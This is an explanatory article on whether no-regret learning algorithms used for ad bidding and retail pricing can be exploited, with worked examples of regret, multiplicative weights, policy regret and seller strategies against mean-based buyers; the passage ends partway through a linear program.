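# Learning agents in repeated ad auctions and retail pricing: do regret guarantees protect them from exploitation?

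## How do algorithms bid for ads and set prices, and what is regret?

Software bids for the chance to show online ads, one page view at a time, and adjusts online retail prices as sales come in and competitors move. Many of these programs learn by trial. They place a bid or post a price, record what it earned, and shift toward whatever has earned most. Computer scientists usually judge such a program by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by using the best single bid or price in every round. A program is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proposes this property as a stand-in for rationality in markets where algorithms replace people. The property holds for any sequence of events, even a hostile one, but whether it protects a program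 against an opponent depends on the details of the market and of the definition.

### Ad auctions

An *impression* is one showing of an ad to one person. Each time someone opens a web page or types a search, the platform auctions the impression among advertisers. A bidder's value for the impression is the most that would be worth paying for it, and often comes from a model's estimate of the chance of a click or purchase. The highest bidder wins. In a *first-price auction* the winner pays its own bid; in a *second-price auction* it pays the highest losing bid. In either format the seller can set a *reserve price*, the lowest bid it will accept. A lone bidder who wins a second-price auction pays the reserve.

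Suppose an impression is worth 10 to an advertiser and the best rival bid is 4. In the second-price auction, the advertiser can bid 10. Its bid determines only whether it wins, and the rival's bid determines the price, so no other bid does better. In the first-price auction, a bid of 10 wins but earns nothing. The advertiser would like to bid just over 4, but it learns the rival's bid only after the auction, if at all. It has to bid below its value to profit, but how far below depends on bids it cannot see.

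Google uses different payment rules for search and display ads. For search ads, an advertiser pays the minimum needed to beat the ad ranked below it, according to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*. Ads are ranked by a score called Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the ad's quality. In Google's example, the top two advertisers score 80 and 50, and an ad needs 40 to appear above the search results. The first pays just enough to beat 50. The second has no eligible rival below it, so it pays just enough to beat 40. Google switched to first-price auctions in 2019 on the exchange where it sells display ads (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*).

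Advertisers increasingly use *autobidding*, in which they state a goal and some limits, such as a daily budget or a target cost per sale, and an agent turns these into a bid for every auction. The agent can be run by the platform or an outside firm. Autobidding has reached chatbots. OpenAI runs auctions for ads inside ChatGPT (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*) and is replacing two manual bid caps with average cost targets (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*).

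Game theorists say that players have *incomplete information* when they lack facts about one another's payoffs. A bidder in a repeated auction knows its own value but not its rivals' values or the rule by which the seller sets reserves. Under Google's *Pricing rules*, buyers on its exchange receive a floor price, but knowing today's floor is not the same as knowing the rule that will set tomorrow's, which may depend on the bidder's own past bids. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a startup bidding on its own name. The startup may have no rivals and still have something to learn, because the search engine can change the reserve as bids come in, though the paper's evidence that this happens is anecdotal. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced that Google, during an antitrust case over its advertising technology,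 had agreed to disclose how its "black-box advertising auctions" work, which may reduce some of the secrecy.

### Retail pricing

A seller on an online marketplace does not collect bids. It posts a price, each buyer takes it or leaves it, and the seller counts its sales before posting the next price. Economists call this *posted pricing*, and they model several sellers doing it at once as *Bertrand competition*. Each seller's profit in a round is

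profit = units sold × (own price − own unit cost),

where the units sold depend on everybody's prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, collect some figures on how common automated pricing is. Algorithms had a hand in pricing about a third of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon products in 2015, and by 2021 more than 130 firms were selling 185 pricing algorithms. These numbers are old and probably too low by now.

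The seller knows its own cost and sees its own profit. Often it can also see its rivals' prices, and algorithms on Amazon and similar marketplaces commonly react to them, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* notes. The seller still does not know its rivals' costs or how many units it would have sold at a price it did not try.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price), with numbers from an example by Bichler and colleagues. If the rival charges 0.4, a seller earns 0.144 by also charging 0.4, and 0.135 by charging 0.3 or 0.5. So 0.4 is the best reply to 0.4, and neither seller gains by changing its price alone. Such a pair of prices is a *Nash equilibrium*, the usual benchmark for competition. If both charged 0.8, each would earn 0.192. That price is *supra-competitive*, meaning clearly above the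 one-round competitive price, and it is hard to sustain because a seller whose rival charges 0.8 can earn about 0.256 by dropping to 0.53. A real seller doesn't know these numbers at first and has to learn what to charge from its own sales, which may or may not lead it to 0.4.

### Regret, with a worked example

Write u_t(b) for what bid b would have earned in round t, given what everyone else did in that round, and b_t for the bid the agent actually placed. After T rounds the agent's *external regret* is

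Regret(T) = max over b of [u_1(b) + … + u_T(b)] − [u_1(b_1) + … + u_T(b_T)].

The first bracket is the total that the best single bid, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. The second is what the agent earned. For a seller, the definition is the same, with prices in place of bids.

The table follows a bidder with a value of 10 through six first-price auctions. It can bid 3, 5 or 7, which earns 7, 5 or 3 respectively if it wins and nothing if it loses. The second column gives the bid to beat, which is either a rival's bid or the reserve price.

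| Round | Bid to beat | Bid 3 earns | Bid 5 earns | Bid 7 earns | Agent's bid | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 14 | 25 | 18 | | 20 |

The best fixed bid is 5, with 25. The agent earned 20, so its regret is 5, or about 0.83 a round.

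Two features of this sum matter a great deal later. The benchmark is modest: a bidder with perfect foresight, choosing the best of the three bids in every round, would have earned 32, and regret takes no account of that. And the second column stays frozen. Had the agent really bid 5 every time, a seller watching its bids might have raised the reserve to 6 and kept it there, and the 25 would never have existed. (*Swap regret*, a stricter measure, makes a separate comparison for the rounds in which the agent used each bid.)

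In real auctions, the value also changes from round to round. When it does, Braverman and colleagues compare the agent with the best fixed rule that assigns a bid to each possible value. Advertisers seem to come fairly close to this standard, at least on Microsoft's Bing, where earlier work they cite found most bidders' behavior consistent with no-regret learning.

### Multiplicative weights

An agent must randomize to guarantee vanishing regret in all circumstances. If its rule involves no randomness, a hostile opponent that can predict its next choice can make that choice earn 0 and every other choice earn 1. While this continues, the agent earns nothing, but some fixed choice earns at least half the maximum. The obvious rule of choosing whatever has earned most so far is vulnerable in this way.

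*Multiplicative weights*, also known as exponential weights or Hedge, is the standard way to do it.

1. Give every bid a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw a bid at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
3. After the round, work out what each bid would have earned, and multiply its weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power payoff/h. Here h is the largest payoff possible in a round, and ε, the *learning rate*, sets how fast the weights move.
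4. Go back to step 2.

In the table h is 7. With ε = 1, a payoff of 7 doubles a bid's weight, a payoff of 5 multiplies it by 1.64 and a payoff of 3 by 1.35. The three bids start with a probability of a third each. Their probabilities are 25, 41 and 34 percent after round 1 and 18, 54 and 27 percent after round 6, so the algorithm has begun to settle on a bid of 5. Its expected earnings over the six rounds are about 19.1, slightly less than the agent in the table earns.

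Six rounds are too few to draw conclusions from, because the guarantee concerns long runs. With k possible bids and ε set to √(ln k / T), Hartline shows that expected regret is at most 2h√(T ln k), whatever the opponents do. For six rounds this bound is about 36, which is more than the best bid earned, so it is uninformative. At T = 10,000 the bound is about 1,470, or 0.15 a round. If the six-round pattern kept repeating, the best fixed bid would earn 4.17 a round, so the algorithm would give up at most 3.5 percent of that. At a million rounds the bound per round is ten times smaller. When regret is "of order √T", a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times as much total regret.

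This safety requires the algorithm to learn slowly. At T = 10,000 the prescribed ε is about 0.01, and even a payoff of 7 raises a bid's weight by only one percent. Past payoffs therefore affect the algorithm's choices for a long time, and anyone who knows them can compute its current probabilities.

### What the agent sees, and EXP3

Step 3 requires the payoffs of all the bids, including those the agent did not place, which researchers call *full feedback*. A bidder gets it if it learns the bid to beat after every auction, because it can then fill in a whole row of the table. When Google moved its exchange to first-price auctions, it said it would tell buyers the minimum bid to win after each auction closed. *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a case with less feedback, in which the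 bidder sees the top competing bid only after a loss. The least informative case is *bandit feedback*, where the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. For bidders this means learning only whether they won, which *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (2025) describes as common in practice. Retailers typically get bandit feedback too, because they never see the sales they would have made at another price.

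*EXP3* adapts multiplicative weights to bandit feedback by dividing the payoff it sees by the probability with which it chose that bid, and entering zero for all the others. If it places the bid of 5 with probability 0.4 and earns 5, it records 12.5 for that bid. It records 0 for that bid the other six times in ten, so the average is 5, the true payoff. The estimates are therefore right on average, though much noisier than with full feedback. The version in Hartline's review also tries a bid at random every so often, which keeps the probabilities it divides by from getting too close to zero. An analysis that Hartline cites bounds EXP3's expected regret by 2.63h√(kT ln k). In the three-bid example at T = 10,000, that is about 0.33 per round, a little over twice the figure for full feedback, and the gap widens with the number of bids.

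That bound assumes a fixed menu of bids. A bidder free to name any amount needs a finer menu as T grows, and if it learns only whether it won, its regret grows like T^(2/3). Foscari, Tullii and Perchet (2026), in *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer*, show how a platform can push a bidder toward this slower rate. In their model, the bidder sees the top competing bid after each loss, but the platform may report a higher fake bid instead. The fake bids never change who wins. With honest reports, the bidder can achieve regret of order √T. If the fakes hide most of the real bids, regret rises to order T^(2/3). At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 464 instead of 100. An agent that believes the reports also overestimates the competition and bids too high.

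### Welfare, Myerson revenue and the possible exploiters

To tell whether a seller has exploited a learner, we need to know how much the seller could expect to earn with no learning to exploit. Suppose a single buyer's value v in each round is 1, 2 or 3, each with probability one third. A posted price p sells when v is at least p, so it brings in p × Pr[v ≥ p] on average. A price of 1 always sells and brings in 1, a price of 2 sells two times in three and brings in 1.33 on average, and a price of 3 sells one time in three and brings in 1 on average. The best price is therefore 2. Its average revenue of 1.33 is the *Myerson revenue*, named after the economist Roger Myerson, which is the most a seller can expect in one round from rational bidders.

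*Welfare* is the total value that the winners place on what they get. If the buyer always received the item, welfare would average 2. At a price of 2, the seller gets 1.33 of this on average, the buyer gets 0.33 from the times when its value is 3, and the remaining 0.33 is lost because a buyer with value 1 doesn't buy.

Braverman and colleagues observe that a seller can always collect about the Myerson revenue from a no-regret buyer by posting the best price every round. The buyer soon learns to buy when its value is above the price and not to buy when it is below. Anything the seller earns beyond 1.33 a round must come from the way the buyer learns, and this extra revenue is at most 0.67 a round unless the buyer ends up paying more than the items are worth to it.

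The seller, or the platform acting for it, is the most obvious exploiter because it sets the reserve prices, holds the record of past bids, and sometimes runs the bidding agent as well. A rival bidder might also bid high for a while to teach an agent that modest bids lose. A rival seller might set prices to influence a competitor's pricing algorithm, and buyers might delay purchases so that the algorithm learns that high prices don't sell. The agent's own user could exploit it too, since an advertiser who gives its autobidder a false value may do better than one who gives the true value.

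## What does a regret guarantee promise against an opponent who anticipates it?

As the six-auction example showed, external regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, even if a seller would have answered a steady bid of 5 with a higher reserve. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that when the opponent adapts, external regret compares the agent with an impossible player who bids one way while the opponent reacts to different bids. An agent can even achieve low regret by provoking its opponent into making every action equally bad. The agent then loses heavily, but no fixed action would have done better against the moves the opponent actually made.

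### Policy regret

They propose a different benchmark, *policy regret*, which lets the opponent react. Write u_t(b_1, …, b_t) for the payoff in round t when it depends on everything the agent has done so far. Then

Policy regret(T) = max over b of [u_1(b) + u_2(b, b) + … + u_T(b, …, b)] − [what the agent earned].

The first bracket is what the agent would have earned by choosing b from the start, with the opponent responding to b throughout. If the opponent doesn't respond to the agent's choices, the two kinds of regret are the same.

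The pricing example from the previous section, where the Nash price is 0.4, shows how much they can differ. Suppose the rival copies the agent's previous price and the agent charges the same price in every round.

| Agent's price | Agent earns per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.064 | 0 |

At a price of 0.8, the agent has large external regret because it could have earned 0.256 by undercutting the rival if the rival's price had stayed at 0.8. But this rival copies the agent's price, so it would have matched the cut, and 0.8 is the best constant price against it. At 0.4, the agent has zero external regret but earns a quarter less than at 0.8.

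Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, find the same conflict in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players with vanishing external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players who copy each other's last move, starting with cooperation, earn 0.6 each, and their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. (For pricing, of course, the "cooperative" outcome is the one that customers would rather not have.)

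Policy regret is the better measure of what the agent gave up, but no algorithm can guarantee to keep it low against every opponent. Consider a lone bidder with a value of 10 in repeated second-price auctions, who can bid 3, 5 or 7. The seller sets the reserve at 0 in the first round. If the first bid is 5, the seller raises the reserve to 8 for all later rounds. Otherwise, the reserve stays at 0. An agent that opens with 5 earns 10 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while opening with 3 would have earned 10 every round. Its external regret is still zero, because in each round all three bids would have done equally well. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that every learning algorithm has an opponent that permanently punishes an opening move the algorithm is reasonably likely to make.

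The usual solution is to assume that the opponent's reactions depend only on the agent's last m moves. The agent can then hold each action for a batch of τ rounds and treat the batch as a single round of learning. Only the first m rounds of each batch reflect the previous action, which adds about mT/τ to the regret in total. Learning from T/τ batches instead of T rounds raises ordinary regret from order √T to order √(τT). Setting τ near T^(1/3) balances these two terms and gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). However, a platform with a complete record of past bids can react to moves much older than the last m, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. Liu and colleagues compare the agent with a broader set of alternatives, including strategies that react to the opponent and change over time. They also need limits on memory, and show that without them regret grows linearly in the worst case.

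*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives a more favorable case. When both sides run *stable* no-regret algorithms, each side's policy regret vanishes along with its external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last m moves it saw would barely change what it does next, as is true of multiplicative weights and EXP3. However, the theorem's comparison changes only the agent's last m moves, and m has to be well below √T, which is 100 when T is 10,000. It therefore does not count what a slow-moving opponent would have done after thousands of rounds of different treatment. The theorem also does not cover an opponent who plans instead of learning.

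### Regret and exploitation are separate questions

Regret of either kind compares the agent's payoff with the payoffs of its own alternatives. It doesn't measure how much the opponent earned, so a learner can have low regret while the opponent takes most of the money.

Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018) construct such a case in *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior*. The buyer's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so it averages 2 and the Myerson revenue is 1.33 a round. The seller keeps a running average of the bids it has accepted. While the average is at least 1.8, it sells to the buyer every round at whatever the buyer bids. Once the average falls below 1.8, it accepts only bids of at least 2, each with a probability of just under one in ten. After accepting one, it goes back to selling every round at the buyer's bid.

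A buyer who bids 1.8 every round earns 0.2 a round on average, and a buyer in bad standing earns less. So a buyer with low policy regret almost always stays in good standing and pays about 1.8 a round, far above the Myerson revenue. The buyer has no reason for regret, because nothing else would have done better against this seller. The seller profits from committing to a harsh long-run rule rather than from the buyer's learning, because with a slightly lower chance of acceptance, a buyer who plans just one round ahead also pays about 1.8.

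The *learner* is the player using a learning algorithm, and the *optimizer* is the player who knows that algorithm and plans around it. To isolate what the optimizer gains from the learning itself, we compare its earnings with what it could earn from a player who isn't learning. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimizer can earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, when the other player gives its best response.

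In the pricing example, a seller that commits to a price of 0.457 can expect its rival to respond with 0.419. The first seller then earns about 0.146, which is its Stackelberg value, and the rival earns 0.158. Each would earn 0.144 at the Nash price of 0.4. For a seller facing a single buyer with a fresh value each round, the Stackelberg value is the Myerson revenue, as Hartline notes.

*Exploitation* means that the optimizer earns more per round than its Stackelberg value because the other side learns in a predictable way. By this definition, the seller in the pricing example who earns 0.146 instead of 0.144 isn't exploiting anyone, since it could have earned the same against a perfectly rational rival.

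### What an optimizer can always get

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an optimizer can get its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy every round without announcing it, and the learner finds the best response from experience.

The one complication in the proof is that the learner may have two best responses and choose the one that is worse for the optimizer. Let b be the response the optimizer prefers.

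1. Assume that b is not weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well as b against everything the optimizer could do. Then some strategy of the optimizer makes b strictly better than every other action, by at least some amount κ.
2. The optimizer mixes a small share δ of this strategy into its Stackelberg strategy. Now b is the unique best response, and every round in which the learner does something else costs the learner at least δκ on average.
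3. The learner's total regret is at least δκ times the number of such rounds. Since its regret per round vanishes, so does the share of rounds in which it strays from b.
4. The optimizer gives up an amount per round proportional to δ, and it can make δ as small as it likes.

The opponent earns at least V − ε per round for any ε > 0, where V is the Stackelberg value, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. That term can shrink slowly. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the learner chooses among three actions with multiplicative weights, and a wrong response lowers its payoff by 0.1. Under the regret bound from the previous section, the learner can then respond wrongly in up to about 2,100 of 10,000 rounds, or 21 percent, and in up to about 2 percent of a million rounds.

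### When external regret is enough

In a *constant-sum* game, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number C, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Deng and colleagues prove that in such games no optimizer can average more than V per round against a no-regret learner, again apart from a vanishing amount.

Let α be the frequencies with which the optimizer used each of its actions over the whole game. The total payoff of any fixed learner action depends only on these frequencies, not on the order of play. The learner therefore earns at least as much per round as its best single response to α would have earned, minus its average regret. Since the two players' payoffs add up to C, the optimizer earns at most what it would get by playing α against that response, plus the learner's average regret. The payoff from playing α against that response can't exceed V, because V is the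 most the optimizer can secure in a constant-sum game against a player who responds as harmfully as possible, and α is one of the strategies it could have used.

Over 10,000 rounds with three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights limits the optimizer's excess to an average of about 0.02 per round. A clever optimizer can still collect some excess within this limit.

The proof turns a lower bound on the learner's payoff into an upper bound on the optimizer's, which works only because the two payoffs have a constant sum. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) similarly distinguishes zero-sum games, where a regret guarantee limits what the optimizer's best plan can earn, from general-sum games, where the guarantee alone does not.

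### A three-action game

Deng and colleagues show by example that the optimizer can earn well above its Stackelberg value in a general game. The attack works on any *mean-based* learner, a class that Braverman and colleagues introduced. An action's score is the total it would have earned over all the rounds so far. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever an action's score is more than γT behind another action's, it plays the weaker action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. The result is troubling because this definition fits ordinary, sensible learning algorithms. Multiplicative weights, EXP3 and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader (which adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest) are all mean-based, at least in their common versions.

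In the table, the first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The paper has a small positive number in place of 0.1, which shrinks as T grows.

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer would get 2 if it played Bottom while the learner played Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. It can get 0 by always playing Top, since the learner then responds with Left.

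Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half. With T = 10,000 and a learner that always picks the action with the highest score, the game goes as follows.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Scores at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 | 500 |
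| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 | −500 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 | 0 |

The optimizer earns 0.9 a round instead of 0. As the 0.1 shrinks, Left loses its lead sooner after the switch, and the optimizer's average earnings per round approach 1.

Mid is the right response to Bottom, and a player who noticed the switch would have moved to Mid and earned 1 a round for the rest of the game. The learner doesn't, because Mid's score is −5,000 after the first half and only catches up with Right's as the game ends. The learner's total is 0, and the best fixed action would also have earned 0, so its external regret is zero. Its policy regret is also zero, because the optimizer follows a schedule that doesn't depend on what the learner does. Replacing external regret with policy regret would therefore not have helped.

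A real algorithm moves between actions more gradually than this. With multiplicative weights at the learning rate from the previous section, the optimizer averages about 0.6 a round over 10,000 rounds, because the learner spends part of the first half on Right while Left's lead slowly grows. Over a million rounds, the optimizer averages about 0.87. The learner's regret in the 10,000-round game is roughly 0.008 a round, well within its guarantee.

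The example needs three actions because, as Deng and colleagues prove, no optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount when the learner has only two, even in games that aren't constant-sum. With three or more, the optimizer's possible gain depends on the game and the algorithm. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) compute an upper bound on what an optimizer can get from any no-regret learner. They use a linear program to find the mix of action pairs that pays the optimizer most, among all mixes in which the learner couldn't gain by switching to one fixed action. For the game above, the bound is about 1.05 a round, a little more than the optimizer got. No-regret algorithms differ widely in how much of this bound an optimizer can reach. In every game, some no-regret algorithm lets the optimizer reach it in full,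 though that algorithm may be rather contrived. In some games, the optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg value from mean-based learners, even though the bound is higher.

The learner doesn't always end up worse off. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who pays a learning worker for each success. The worker can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. A success is worth 1 to the employer. The best fixed payment earns the employer 1/3 a round, but the employer can earn more by paying slightly over 2/3 per success for half the game and nothing afterwards. The worker makes a full effort while the pay lasts, then keeps making a moderate effort without pay, because that action still has a good score from the paid rounds. The employer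 averages 5/12 a round, and the worker ends up with about zero. In some other games of this type, however, both sides do better than under the best fixed payment, because the arrangement gets more useful work done. Exploitation, as defined here, concerns only the optimizer's earnings, so whether the learner loses has to be checked separately.

### Why ad auctions and pricing lack the constant-sum protection

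Every dollar a bidder pays goes to the seller, but an auction isn't constant-sum, because the item is worth something to the bidder and whether it sells depends on what both of them do. The combined gain of the seller and the buyer whose value is 1, 2 or 3 averages 2 a round at a price of 1, but only 1.67 at a price of 2. The game between two rival bidders isn't constant-sum either, because if they drive each other's bids up, both lose and the seller gains.

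In retail pricing the third party is the customer. The two sellers together earn 0.288 a round when both charge 0.4, and 0.384 when both charge 0.8. Hartline gives a similar example in which both sellers can gain from prices above the competitive level. The sellers' interests are partly aligned, and one seller can still steer the other even if the other's pricing rule guarantees low regret.

The constant-sum theorem can't rule out an exploit in a given market, but that doesn't prove one exists. Whether one does depends on the auction format and the learning rule. Braverman and colleagues show that when a lone bidder runs a mean-based algorithm, the seller can take almost the whole 2 a round and leave the bidder with next to nothing.

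## How can a seller take more from a buyer that learns?

A seller can make a high bid profitable for a while and then raise its price. A mean-based buyer keeps placing the bid because its past results are still good overall. Braverman and colleagues analyze this strategy with one seller and one buyer over T rounds. The buyer gets a new value in each round from a distribution that both sides know, but only the buyer sees the value. In each round, the seller sets a chance of winning and a price for every possible bid, with higher bids winning at least as often and paying at least as much as lower ones. The buyer never pays more than it bid, and it can always bid 0, which wins nothing and costs nothing.

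The buyer runs a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each value it might have, so its experience at one value doesn't affect its bids at another. The same mathematics applies to a population of buyers who arrive at random and whom the seller can't tell apart, each with a fixed value and its own algorithm.

### Free at first, then expensive

In the paper's example, the buyer's value is 0.25 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the average is 0.5. Posted prices of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 each earn an average of 0.25 a round, and no other price earns more. The Myerson revenue is therefore T/4 over T rounds, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

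Suppose that the seller allows only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 1 always wins, and it costs nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second half. For each buyer value, the table shows the score of a bid of 1 at the end of each stretch, meaning what the bid would have earned so far if the buyer had had that value in every round.

| Rounds | Price | Score at value 0.25 | Score at value 0.5 | Score at value 1 | Seller collects |
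|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 8,001–12,000 | 1 | −3,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

At value 0.25, the buyer gains 0.25 in each free round and loses 0.75 in each paid one. Its surplus runs out at round 8,000, and it then bids 0. At value 0.5, it gains 0.5 in each free round and loses 0.5 in each paid one, so its surplus lasts exactly until the end. At value 1, it breaks even on every paid purchase and never has a reason to stop. The seller therefore sells at a price of 1 in all of the first 2,000 rounds after the free period and in about half of the last 4,000. It collects 4,000 in total, which is T/3 instead of T/4.

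The buyer's regret is zero at every value. At value 0.5 it ends with no surplus, but always bidding 0 would also have left it with none. It would have done better to stop buying at round 8,000, as it does at value 0.25, while it still had a surplus. External regret compares the buyer's result only with those of fixed bids, so it doesn't include the option of stopping partway through.

Whether the buyer loses depends on the price the seller would otherwise post. The buyer receives items worth 5,500 to it and keeps 1,500 of that value after paying. The three posted prices are equally good for the seller, but they leave the buyer with 3,000 (at a price of 0.25), 1,500 (at 0.5) or nothing (at 1). Compared with a price of 0.5, the buyer is no worse off, and the seller's extra 1,000 comes from sales when the buyer's value is 0.25, which would not happen at that price. Braverman and colleagues end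 by asking whether a buyer could ever benefit from being exploitable. This buyer does if the seller would otherwise post a price of 1.

These figures are for a buyer that always picks the bid with the highest score. If the buyer instead runs multiplicative weights with full feedback, at the learning rate from the first section, the seller still collects about 3,900. The seller loses a little revenue, mostly in rounds near the end when the buyer's value is 0.5, the surplus is almost gone and the algorithm often bids 0.

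### Taking almost everything

With only two bids, the seller misses 2,000 of the items' total value of 6,000, but it can get nearly all of that value by offering more bids. Braverman and colleagues prove that for any mean-based buyer and any ε > 0, some auction earns the seller at least a 1 − ε fraction of the average welfare per round, minus an amount that vanishes as T grows. The same auction works for every distribution of values, and the seller can fix the whole schedule before the first round. No seller can take more than the welfare, because a no-regret buyer can always bid 0, which keeps its total gain from falling much below zero.

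In this auction, each bid first wins nothing, then wins for free, and finally wins at a price of 1. The bids become free one after another, each when the price of the one before it rises to 1. Suppose that T is 10,000 and the first free stage lasts 1,000 rounds.

| Bid | Wins nothing | Wins for free | Wins at a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | 1–1,000 | 1,001–10,000 |
| B | 1–1,000 | 1,001–1,900 | 1,901–10,000 |
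| C | 1–1,900 | 1,901–2,710 | 2,711–10,000 |

Later bids continue the pattern, with each free stage a tenth shorter than the last.

A buyer with value 0.5 starts with A, which has a score of 500 by round 1,000. After that, A loses 0.5 a round while B gains 0.5, so B needs 500 rounds to catch up. The buyer pays 1 in each of those rounds, then switches to B and gets the item for free until round 1,900, when B starts to charge and C starts to catch up. A buyer with value 0.25 has a score of only 250 on A, so it pays for 250 rounds before switching.

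This works without the seller knowing the value v. The old bid's lead over the new one is v times the length of the old bid's free stage. The old bid then loses 1 − v a round and the new one gains v, so the lead shrinks by 1 a round whatever v is. The buyer therefore pays 1 in roughly a share v of the rounds and nothing in the others, which averages about its value. With 22 bids on this schedule, the seller would collect about 0.45 a round from the three-value buyer, out of a possible 0.5. Shorter free stages and more bids bring the revenue closer to 0.5.

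*Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a seller can take almost all the surplus even when an adversary chooses the buyer's value in each round, instead of the value being random.

These gains are much larger than an optimizer can get in a zero-sum game. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds that the optimizer's excess in a zero-sum game is of order √T over T rounds when the learner chooses its learning rate well. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 over a million rounds. The seller's gain in the free-then-expensive auction grows in proportion to T, reaching about 83,000 over a million rounds.

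### Buyers who never overbid

Both of these auctions rely on the buyer bidding 1 for an item it values at less than 1. In an ordinary first-price or second-price auction, bidding above the value never does better than bidding the value, so a sensible buyer might rule out such bids from the start. Ruling them out helps the buyer considerably, but the seller can still earn more than the Myerson revenue.

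Take the same three values and a first-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5 for the first 4,000 of 12,000 rounds and 0.25 afterwards. The buyer can bid 0, 0.25 or 0.5, but never more than its value. (The seller charges a hair less than the bid, so that a buyer bidding its full value prefers winning to losing.)

| Value | What the buyer does | Total paid | Average price per item |
|---|---|---|---|
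| 0.25 | Bids 0.25 and starts winning at round 4,001 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Bids 0.5, then 0.25 once that wins | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Bids 0.5 throughout | 1,500 | 0.50 |

The seller collects 3,500, or 7T/24. The extra money comes from rounds where the buyer's value is 1. Once the reserve falls, a bid of 0.25 would earn this buyer 0.75 a round instead of 0.5. But the bid of 0.5 has a lead of 2,000 by then, and the lower bid gains only 0.25 a round on it, so it needs all of the remaining 8,000 rounds to catch up. At value 0.5, the higher bid has no lead because it has earned the buyer nothing, so the buyer switches immediately. The buyer gets the item in every round at both values but pays 50% more on average at value 1. No truthful auction could charge more at value 1 in this way, because a buyer with value 1 would pretend to have a value of 0.5.

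The falling reserve earns less than the free-then-expensive auction, but a real seller seems more likely to try it. It looks like an ordinary auction, and the seller gives up no revenue up front. The seller makes 0.25 a round before the reserve drops, as with the best posted price, and about 0.31 a round afterwards. In the free-then-expensive auction, the seller is behind the best posted price until round 8,000.

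### The linear program and its missing term

Braverman and colleagues calculate the most that a seller can earn from such buyers with a linear program. Let the possible values be v_1 < v_2 < … < v_m, with probabilities q_1, …, q_m. Write x_i for the share of rounds in which the buyer gets the item when its value is v_i, and u_i for its average profit at that value. The seller's average revenue is then the sum over i of q_i(v_i x_i − u_i). The program maximizes this sum subject to

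u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) x_j for every v_j below v_i,

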